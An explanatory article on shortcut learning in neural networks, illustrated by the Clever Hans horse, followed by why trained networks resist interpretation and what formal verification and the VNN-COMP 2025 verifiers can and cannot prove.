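# Why deep neural networks are hard to verify, and how they can be right for the wrong reason

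## What is a deep network, and what would it mean to check one?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many simple layers in sequence. The input list may hold the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray image, and the output list a score for each possible diagnosis. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that connects the two. It adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until the outputs match a large set of examples that people have labelled. Such networks recognise images and speech, help to steer cars and read medical scans, and many of them score very well on the standard measures. But a network with a good score may still be getting the right labels from a detail that has no bearing on the task, such as the marker a particular hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays.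 How to detect this, or rule it out, depends on what sort of object a network is.

### Layers, weights and training

A layer forms several weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each, and then applies a simple non-linear step to every sum. The most common such step in textbooks is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a layer computes ReLU(Ax + b), where x is the incoming list of numbers, A the table of weights and b the list of constants. Each layer passes its output to the next, and "deep" means that there are many layers. Without a non-linear step between them, many layers could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can.

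Bollig's university lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), include an example small enough to work by hand, a network that outputs the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and its last layer adds the first two results and subtracts the third. Since ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) always equals x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is x₁ when x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise. For inputs 3 and 2, the output is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

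Bollig also gives a second network with the same layout but untidy weights, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to compute the maximum with a small error. Whether it does so for all inputs is much harder to tell from the weights than it was for the first network. Trained networks also have untidy weights, usually millions of them.

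A network that sorts inputs into categories has one output per category, and the category with the highest output is its answer. Training starts from more or less random weights and a measure of error, called the loss, which is small when the right category gets a high score. The training procedure computes the average loss over the labelled examples, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average, shifts every weight a little in the helpful direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. With N examples, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ, the quantity it pushes down is

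(1/N) · Σᵢ loss(network(xᵢ), yᵢ).

In the plain version of the method, the weights are adjusted only to lower the average loss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates the consequence with a network that has to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. It can learn to use anything in the pictures that lowers the average loss, including the water.

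### New examples, old accidents

A network could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers usually shuffle the collection, train on one part and test on the rest. A good test result shows that the network has learned patterns that hold beyond the training examples. But shuffling spreads accidental patterns across both parts too. If the collectors photographed nearly all their waterbirds on lakes, most of the waterbirds in the test set will also be on lakes.

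In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show the limits of such a test. They trained a three-layer network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one on position. All three also fit any new pictures made in the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

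Here, position is a **spurious cue**, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't evidence for it in the intended task. A **shortcut** is a decision rule that relies on such a cue, such as "top right means star", and works only while the cue and the answer occur together. Which cues are spurious depends on the intended task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if someone wanted to sort the bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the proper evidence and the bird's plumage would be the spurious cue. They also distinguish cues that come from the world (waterbirds do spend more time on water) from cues that come from how people collected the data, such as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

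The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object to this kind of definition because a cue can be spurious even if it accompanies the label every time. Their objection seems right. In the stars-and-moons data, position predicts the label perfectly, which is why the shortcut worked so well.

An **internal test** uses unseen data from the same source as the training data, such as new X-rays from the same hospitals. An **external test** uses data from another source, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on those from new ones, because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from and how common pneumonia was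 there. An external test is more demanding, but a model can still pass it for the wrong reason if the new data contain the same misleading patterns as the training data.

The hospital in that example is a **confounder**, something that affects both the input and the label and so links them without a medical reason. It determines which marker appears on the film and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Many machine-learning papers call the cue itself (here, the marker) the confounder, but Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping the word for the common cause, as statisticians do.

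A **group** consists of the examples that share both a label and the presence or absence of a given cue, such as horses without a watermark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses this definition to compare methods for correcting shortcuts. Two labels and one cue give four groups, which can differ greatly in size. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 bird pictures show the bird in front of its usual background. A rule that uses only the background scores 95% overall but gets the other 50 pictures wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. Average training loss and average test accuracy both hide this failure because small groups contribute little to either.

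### Clever Hans

Psychologists met the same difficulty in an animal more than a century ago. In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. Many people suspected a trick, but a commission of thirteen men investigated and reported in September that it had found none. The commission had decent grounds, because Hans answered strangers correctly when von Osten was absent, and horse trainers had watched for months without finding a regular signal. When Hans failed with a questioner who did not know the answer himself, his admirers said the horse had noticed the man's ignorance and lost respect for him.

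Carl Stumpf, a Berlin psychologist and a member of the commission, then led a longer investigation from 13 October to 29 November 1904. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English translation of his account, describes how he varied two conditions that had not been varied in the public exhibitions.

Pfungst first tested whether Hans's accuracy depended on the questioner knowing the answer. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew it with trials in which nobody present did, so that a tired or sulky horse could not explain the difference. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner had not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got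 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the same problems knowing the sums.

So the horse was picking up a cue from the people around him. To find out through which sense, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 trials where he could. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how a test that only partly removes a cue can fail to reveal that a method depends on it. Hans strained to peer round the edge, and in 39 of those 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He answered 72% of these doubtful trials correctly. Had Pfungst counted them as "not seen", he would have concluded that the horse needed no visual sign, and a Berlin newspaper did report that Hans still answered correctly in blinders.

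Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, a person would bend forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans would start tapping. At the expected number, the person would unknowingly jerk his head up very slightly, and Hans would stop. Hans reacted about 0.3 seconds after the jerk, as measured by stopwatch. Pfungst confirmed the cue by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result.

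Under ordinary conditions Hans was right at least nine times in ten, and more trials of the same kind would only have confirmed it. These trials were, in effect, internal tests, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer and stood in plain view. They showed that Hans answered accurately, but it took different experiments to show that he wasn't doing arithmetic. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name, and the **Clever Hans effect** now means correct answers produced by a shortcut.

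Their experiments sometimes follow Pfungst's closely. Benjamin Heinzerling's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019) reviews a study by Niven and Kao of BERT, then one of the best language models. BERT was given a claim, a reason and two further statements, and had to pick the statement that made the argument valid. It chose correctly 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When Niven and Kao withheld the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to complete, BERT still scored 71%. It was relying on single words in the two statements, such as "not", that were correlated with the right answer. When the researchers rebuilt the data so that these words favoured neither answer, BERT's accuracy dropped to chance.

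### Three kinds of check

People who say they have "checked" a network may mean that they tested it on samples, proved something about it, or found out what its answers depend on. Bollig's look-alike network is small enough to check in all three ways.

The look-alike's three sample outputs are each within about 0.2 of the true maximum. Testing on samples gives an estimate of how often, or how nearly, a network is right on inputs like the ones tried, and more samples make that estimate firmer. The estimate does not carry over to other kinds of input. The sample inputs here are all positive. For −5 and −5, two of the look-alike's three weighted sums are negative and the third is zero, so the ReLUs output only zeros and the network outputs 0.07, the constant in the last layer.

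We can tell without further sampling that the look-alike is wrong for every pair of negative numbers. All the weights in its last layer are positive, and a ReLU never gives a negative number, so the output can never fall below 0.07. **Formal verification** uses this kind of reasoning systematically to prove that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. It needs a **specification**, a precise statement of what the system must do. For the maximum of two numbers, that takes one line. For an image classifier, as Bollig remarks, one would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the network.

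Some narrower properties can be written down, for instance that small changes to an image never alter the answer, or that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes. A proof that a network has one of these properties is conclusive, but only for that property. For example, a network that classified images by a large watermark could keep its answer under every tiny change to the pixels. A proof of that stability would be sound, but it wouldn't show that the network was relying on the watermark.

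A **counterfactual test** changes one input and holds the rest fixed to see how much the output depends on it. With inputs 4 and 9, the look-alike returns 9.026. Raising the 4 to 5 changes the output by about 0.005, so here the output depends almost entirely on the 9, as a maximum should. Pfungst's 14 taps were the same kind of test. For images, there are also **attribution maps**, which show how much each part of the image contributed to the output, as calculated by a particular method.

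These methods can expose a shortcut that a high score conceals, but they are weaker at showing that there is none. Delzer and Bender warn that the map for a single image may look reasonable even when the model relies on a spurious cue, because that image may not contain the cue. Someone who understands the task also has to judge whether the evidence is legitimate, since a map that highlights a corner of an X-ray doesn't show whether the corner matters medically. A counterfactual test covers only the feature that somebody thought of changing. With two inputs, one can try changing both, but a photograph has far too many features to test them all. It is therefore much easier to confirm a particular suspicion about a network than to rule out every possible one.

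## Why can the designers not read the rule off the network?

A network's developers can print out every weight, and they know exactly what arithmetic the network performs on them. Bollig points out that a network resembles a computer program because it follows a precise sequence of instructions. But training produces these instructions without any explanation that a developer could compare with what people know about birds or lungs.

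### Millions of weights without labels

DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier that many research groups have trained to read chest X-rays, has about 8 million weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released for public download in 2024, has about 8 billion, and the largest model in the same family has 405 billion. Reading one weight per second without a break would take about three months for DenseNet-121 and about 250 years for Llama 3.1 8B.

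A network's size is only part of the problem. Large computer programs also run to millions of lines, but programmers build them from named parts with separate jobs, so a reader can go straight to the relevant part. A network's weights have no names, and a single weight has no meaning by itself. For example, in Bollig's readable network for the maximum of two numbers, one unit (or neuron, a weighted sum together with its non-linear step) computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the last layer multiplies the result by 1. If we multiply the unit's two incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1, the network computes the same function, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). A large weight therefore needn't mark an important connection. Training the same network again from a different random start also produces different weights, and sometimes a model that is just as accurate but behaves differently on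 unfamiliar inputs.

Developers can't reduce an X-ray classifier's 8 million weights to one weight per pixel for each diagnosis, because the network includes non-linear steps. If its layers computed only weighted sums, developers could do this, then print the resulting weights as a picture and see whether the corner with the hospital's marker stood out.

### A million pieces from forty units

The graph of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. A network of ReLU units therefore computes a function made of straight pieces, and within any one piece it behaves like a single weighted sum. How many pieces there can be is easiest to see with the "tent" function, which takes a number x between 0 and 1:

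t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

For x up to 1/2, the second ReLU outputs zero, so t(x) = 2x. Above 1/2, t(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so two units produce two linear pieces.

Suppose a second layer with the same weights receives the output of the first. An input of 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.8. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first layer's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second layer's output forms a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, the first layer's output falls from 1 to 0, and the second layer's output forms another tent. Together, the two layers have four pieces. Each further layer doubles the number, so k layers have 2ᵏ pieces but need only 2k units. Twenty layers with 40 units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces. Each piece is less than a millionth wide, and across it the output goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

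Telgarsky used this construction in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) to show what deep networks can do that shallow ones can't do without many more units. *A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks* (2019) explains that widening a layer adds functions together, which adds their pieces, while stacking layers feeds one function into another, which multiplies the pieces. Along a line, the output of a network with a single layer of ReLU units can bend only once per unit, so the network would need at least 1,048,575 units to draw the same graph. Having many pieces is useful because a function made of straight pieces needs many to follow a curve closely.

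### Trained networks use far fewer

The tent network was constructed on paper, not trained. For ordinary networks, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the number of units. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, until these reached 95–98% accuracy on test images. They counted the pieces exactly along straight lines through the space of possible images. The count began very close to the number of units, dipped slightly early in training, and recovered, never moving far from its starting value. By this measure, a typical 40-unit network would have about 40 pieces along a line, whereas the tent network has a million. *The empirical size of trained neural networks* (2016) had already found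 trained networks to be much simpler than their number of weights would suggest.

A unit adds a bend only where its weighted sum crosses zero. To add many bends, the sum has to cross zero many times, which takes either very steep slopes or finely coordinated weights. Random weights rarely have these properties, and training doesn't seem to produce them easily. The tent shows how little it takes to lose the pieces. If we halve its weights, from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, the peak drops to 1/2, so the second layer never receives a number above 1/2 and never reaches its own bend. Twenty layers then compute the same two-piece tent as one. Hanin and Rolnick found that a little random noise in the weights of such a network also destroys most of its pieces.

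*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the size of the weights with a mathematical norm instead of counting units. For the tent construction, this norm grows exponentially with the number of repetitions, however many layers the network has, so the advantage of depth disappears.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes the million pieces as typical. It doesn't make trained networks readable, though, because images vary in far more than one direction. In a flat slice through three digit images, a network with 192 units had on the order of 192², or about 37,000, pieces. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the same two researchers derived a general bound for random weights. With n units and d inputs, the average number of pieces per unit of volume is at most

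(T·n)ᵈ / d!  if n ≥ d, and 2ⁿ if n ≤ d,

where T is a constant. (Strictly, the bound counts the patterns of units that are on and off, and a network never has more straight pieces than patterns.) The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, and in experiments the count stayed near its starting level through training, even when the network had to memorise its examples. But d, the number of inputs, appears as an exponent. For 192 units and 784 pixels the second case applies, and 2¹⁹² is about 6 × 10⁵⁷. An upper bound need not be reached, but a single layer of 192 units with randomly chosen weights does reach it, because there every combination of "on" and "off" units occurs for some input.

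The developers can easily find the piece that contains any one image. They run the network, note which units are on, and multiply out the weights to get an exact formula, which holds only within that piece. In the MNIST networks, the average distance from an input to the edge of its piece was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units, so the edges are closer in larger networks. Another picture of the same digit will normally fall in a different piece, with a different formula. The developers can therefore explain each answer as a weighted sum of pixels, but they don't have one rule that covers every answer. A proof about a set of images has to deal with every piece the set touches.

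### One unit for several concepts, several units for one

A network might also be described by the features it detects, and this description could be much shorter than a list of pieces. A network that recognises horses, for example, might contain something that detects manes and something that detects hooves. The obvious way to look for such features is to find out what each unit responds to, and researchers have found units in image models that appear to stand for visual concepts.

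In language models, designers often can't read the rule by checking what each unit responds to. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, note that units typically respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They suspect that part of the reason is "superposition", in which a model represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose that a network has two units and must keep track of fur, wheels and printed text. It could use the first unit for fur, the second for wheels, and both at half strength for text. That works well as long as the three seldom occur together, but the first unit will then respond to both fur and text, and no unit will respond to text alone.

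According to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the features that people can interpret are typically combinations of a very large number of units. Even Bollig's tiny network for the maximum spreads the value of x₂ over two units, ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), neither of which has the value for every input. An X-ray model could likewise rely on a hospital's marker without having a unit for it, and switching off the units that respond to the marker might damage the model's ability to detect other things.

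Researchers now disagree about how bad the mixing is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many units of Llama 3.1 8B matter for making a verb agree with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set each remaining unit to its average activity. About 200 units, out of several hundred thousand, were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly.

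Earlier work had needed far more units, partly because it took its measurements after a further weighted sum had mixed the units' outputs. Measuring before that step made the sets about 100 times smaller. This undermines the claim that units are a hopeless starting point. It is weaker evidence that each unit has a single meaning, because a small set of units can control one behaviour and still take part in many others. Agreement in short, uniform sentences is also about as simple as grammar gets.

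### Separating the features

**Sparse autoencoders** are a common tool for separating mixed concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network, which researchers train on the internal activity of the model they want to understand. It takes the list of activity values x from one layer and computes a longer list f of "features":

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

The autoencoder then approximates x as a weighted sum of those features. Training penalises errors in the approximation and having many features active at once. In the example with two units, the autoencoder would ideally learn three features, one each for fur, wheels and text. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with eight times as many features as there were numbers in the list they took apart. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label such as "Texas".

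Arora and colleagues list several faults of the method. The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, and the difference has no interpretation. One concept can split into several features, and a specific feature can take over cases that a more general one should cover, so features may still have mixed meanings. People write the labels, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues warn that such labels are usually too coarse to capture exactly when a feature is active.

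Features alone don't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced **attribution graphs** in an attempt to trace the steps. These differ from the attribution maps mentioned earlier, which mark parts of an input. The researchers first train a replacement for part of the model. It uses sparse features to predict the output of the layers that process each word, and one feature can contribute to several later layers. They then run the model on one prompt, hold fixed its "attention" (the mechanism that moves information between words), and add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong on that prompt. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. The graph shows the features as points and these effects as arrows.

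Such a graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they also test it on the original model by suppressing or inserting features.

The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given a sentence that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This counterfactual test confirmed that the intermediate step contributed to the answer. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas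 to Austin that skipped the state. So the model used both reasoning and simple association, which nobody could have learned from the answer alone.

### How much do these methods explain?

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their published examples are a biased selection.

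Ameisen and colleagues give more technical percentages, each measuring something different. In a small 18-layer language model, the replacement on its own predicted the same next word or word-part as the original for 50% of test prompts. These prompts included only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which left out the easy ones. The error in rebuilding the internal activity was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

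They also scored individual graphs. In one they offer as representative, 80% of the important inputs to its points came from features and the rest from the uninterpretable correction terms. The graph scored 61% on a stricter measure, which rewards complete explanations from prompt to answer. Pruning a graph typically removes nine-tenths of its points and reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth.

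None of these figures covers how the model determines where to attend, because the method holds attention fixed. For some prompts, that is the main thing to explain. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three dates, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945.

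*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a newer way to read a model's internal activity as a short list of words that the model is disposed to use later. The part of the activity that can be read this way never accounts for more than 10% of its variance, a measure of how much the activity varies. One of the paper's experiments shows that this percentage does not measure how much of the computation the method explains.

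The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. They split the internal representation of each item into a readable part, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and an unreadable remainder. When they replaced the readable part with another item's, that other item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. The readable part, though small, therefore had most of the effect on which item the model named. For tasks the model performs automatically, such as producing fluent text, most of the computation seems to happen outside the readable part.

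### Missing tools, or no short description?

Some evidence suggests that networks are opaque only because the tools for reading them are still immature. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features improved their replacements. Arora and colleagues obtained much smaller sets of units from the same model by measuring in a better place and ranking the units better. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. Anthropic's researchers compare their methods to early microscopes and expect better methods to replace them. The tent network also supports this view. A list of its million pieces would look chaotic, but the function can be described in one line as applying t twenty times. A large number of pieces therefore doesn't rule out a short description.

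But a short description may not exist either. Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding. Even in simple cases, they write, a faithful account of the mechanism apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and their diagrams are simplifications of it. We should expect this of a language model, because a complete description has to include everything the model has learned. A model that can name the capital of every American state, for example, must store those fifty pairs somewhere, and the description has to list them. Better tools could label what is stored but couldn't reduce the amount. An X-ray classifier has much less to store, so a complete description of one might be much shorter, but the papers on attribution graphs concern language models and don't settle that.

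The second view seems more likely for a large network as a whole, while the first has already proved partly right for single behaviours such as verb agreement. An account of one behaviour may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a model relies on a hospital marker. But even if the account shows no sign of the marker, the model may still rely on it in a way that the method doesn't capture. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that, when auditing language models for dangerous behaviour, failing to find a problem is only modest evidence that the model is safe, because their present methods could easily miss one.

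## What can be proved about a network, and where does proof stop?

Formal verification can rule out failures that testing on samples or searching for mechanisms may miss, if someone can state the property exactly and a program can find the proof in a reasonable time.

### The question in symbols

Let f be the function that the network computes, D a set of inputs, and S the set of outputs that count as safe. The question is whether

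f(x) ∈ S for all x in D.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers, the programs that try to answer this question, usually search for a counterexample, an x in D for which f(x) lies outside S. If a verifier finds one, the property is false, and the user can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

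Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, which is defined around a single image x₀ that the network correctly puts in category c. D consists of all images x in which every pixel is within a small number ε of its value in x₀, or |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. S consists of all outputs in which c has the highest score. A proof of this property is a **robustness certificate** for x₀. It covers more images than anyone could test, but they are all nearly identical to x₀, and each new photograph needs its own proof.

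### A proof by hand

A network with two units is enough to show how verifiers work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose that we want to prove y ≤ 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the possible range of each number through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range for y is correct but too loose to settle the question, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could be 1 at once. In fact, one is large only when x₁ exceeds x₂, and the other only when x₂ exceeds x₁.

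We can do better by keeping each bound as a formula in the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here l = −1 and u = 1, which gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

Adding the two cancels the inputs and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property. For a lower bound, any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 works. A widely used method called CROWN chains such lines through all the layers, working backwards from the output. Its successor, α-CROWN, also adjusts the lower slopes unit by unit to make the final bound as tight as it can.

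Linear bounds can also be too loose to prove a true claim, such as that h₁ and h₂ are never both 0.4 or more. When x₁ = x₂, the two formulas above allow both to be as large as 0.5. We can prove the claim by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁. One of the two is zero in each case, so they can't both be 0.4 or more. The same two cases also prove y ≤ 1 again.

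Following ranges or lines through the layers is called **bound propagation**. On its own it is *incomplete*. Any property it proves does hold, but it may end without an answer, as the simple ranges did here. A *complete* method always reaches an answer given enough time, and most complete verifiers do so by **branch and bound**. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole of D. If these don't settle the property, it picks an undecided unit, one whose weighted sum could be positive or negative, and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. The bounds within each subproblem are tighter. The verifier drops any subproblem that the bounds now settle and splits the others again.

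With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Good bounds let the verifier drop a subproblem early, along with all the cases inside it. Poor bounds can get worse quickly as networks get deeper. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin saved memory by replacing linear bounds with simple ranges in parts of several networks that classify handwritten digits. The final bounds stayed practically the same in a two-layer network, but moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one. All these bounds were still valid, but ones as loose as those in the six-layer network are unlikely to show which digit has the highest score.

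### Why no method is fast on every network

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a method that did it quickly in every case could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles are formulas such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes the whole formula true. The network gets one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and small groups of units do the work of the logical words:

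- "not A" becomes 1 − a.
- For "A or B or not C", the network forms the sum s = a + b + (1 − c) and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 0 if s is 0 and 1 if s is at least 1.
- To join n brackets with "and", it adds their results and computes ReLU(sum − (n − 1)), which is 1 only if every bracket gives 1.

An input of 0.5 would count as half true and half false, so it could satisfy contradictory brackets. The network therefore has an extra output for each letter. For the letter a, this is 1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − a) − ReLU(a − 1/2), which, for a between 0 and 1, is zero only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether any input makes the main output 1 and all the extra outputs 0 has solved the puzzle.

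Checking a counterexample is easy by comparison. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a single weighted sum, and we can use standard methods to check quickly whether any input with that pattern violates the property. Verification is hard because there are so many patterns.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) write in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that Katz and colleagues claimed this result in 2017 and that Sälzer and Lange showed it in 2021. Lange and Sälzer are judging their own contribution, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin still credit the 2017 paper, but the two accounts agree on the result itself. The result concerns the worst case. A particular trained network may be much easier to verify, and verifiers depend on that.

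### Proofs that use the network's structure

Understanding what a network does can make a proof much shorter. In the worked example, y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and anyone who notices this can see at once that y never exceeds 1.

The saving is larger for the twenty-layer tent network from the previous section. Suppose we want to prove that its output stays between 0 and 1 whenever its input does. With simple ranges, the upper bound doubles at every layer and ends at 1,048,576. Checking the straight pieces one by one would take that many cases. But every layer computes the same tent, so we only need to check that one tent keeps numbers between 0 and 1 in that range, which takes two cases. Applying this twenty times proves the result for the whole network. Linear bounds with well-chosen slopes prove the same result layer by layer, without anyone having to notice that the layers are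 identical.

A trained network doesn't come with such a description, so researchers would have to discover one, and it would have to be exact or have a guaranteed limit on its error. The replacement models used to build attribution graphs fall far short of this, because their error is measured as an average over sample text, and a proof would need a bound that holds for every input.

### What verifiers can do now

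Developers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. In the 2025 round, seven verifiers competed on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time, and they lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

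The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 main instances, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That share is slightly inflated because 1,080 of the instances come from a single benchmark of very small networks. α,β-CROWN solved 92% of the others. The table gives its results on six benchmarks, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues. The last two belong to the additional set.

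| Benchmark | Task | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
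| ViT | Photographs, 10 categories | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGGNet16 | Photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for the largest network in the table, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves few units undecided. It failed on 75 of 200 instances for the ViT networks, which are small versions of the vision transformer, a newer type of image model with more complicated non-linear steps. That failure rate partly reflects selection, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the instances that a simple linear-bound method could prove and those for which a standard attack found a counterexample.

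The properties in the ViT benchmark are also modest. Each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The designers made the two networks shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed. The networks classify only about 60% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so a certificate for either would apply to a rather poor classifier.

Verifiers are programs, and some have reported proofs of false properties. One benchmark contains 50 false properties, each with a counterexample that is hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of them, and another verifier, CORA, reported proofs for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had designed the benchmark.

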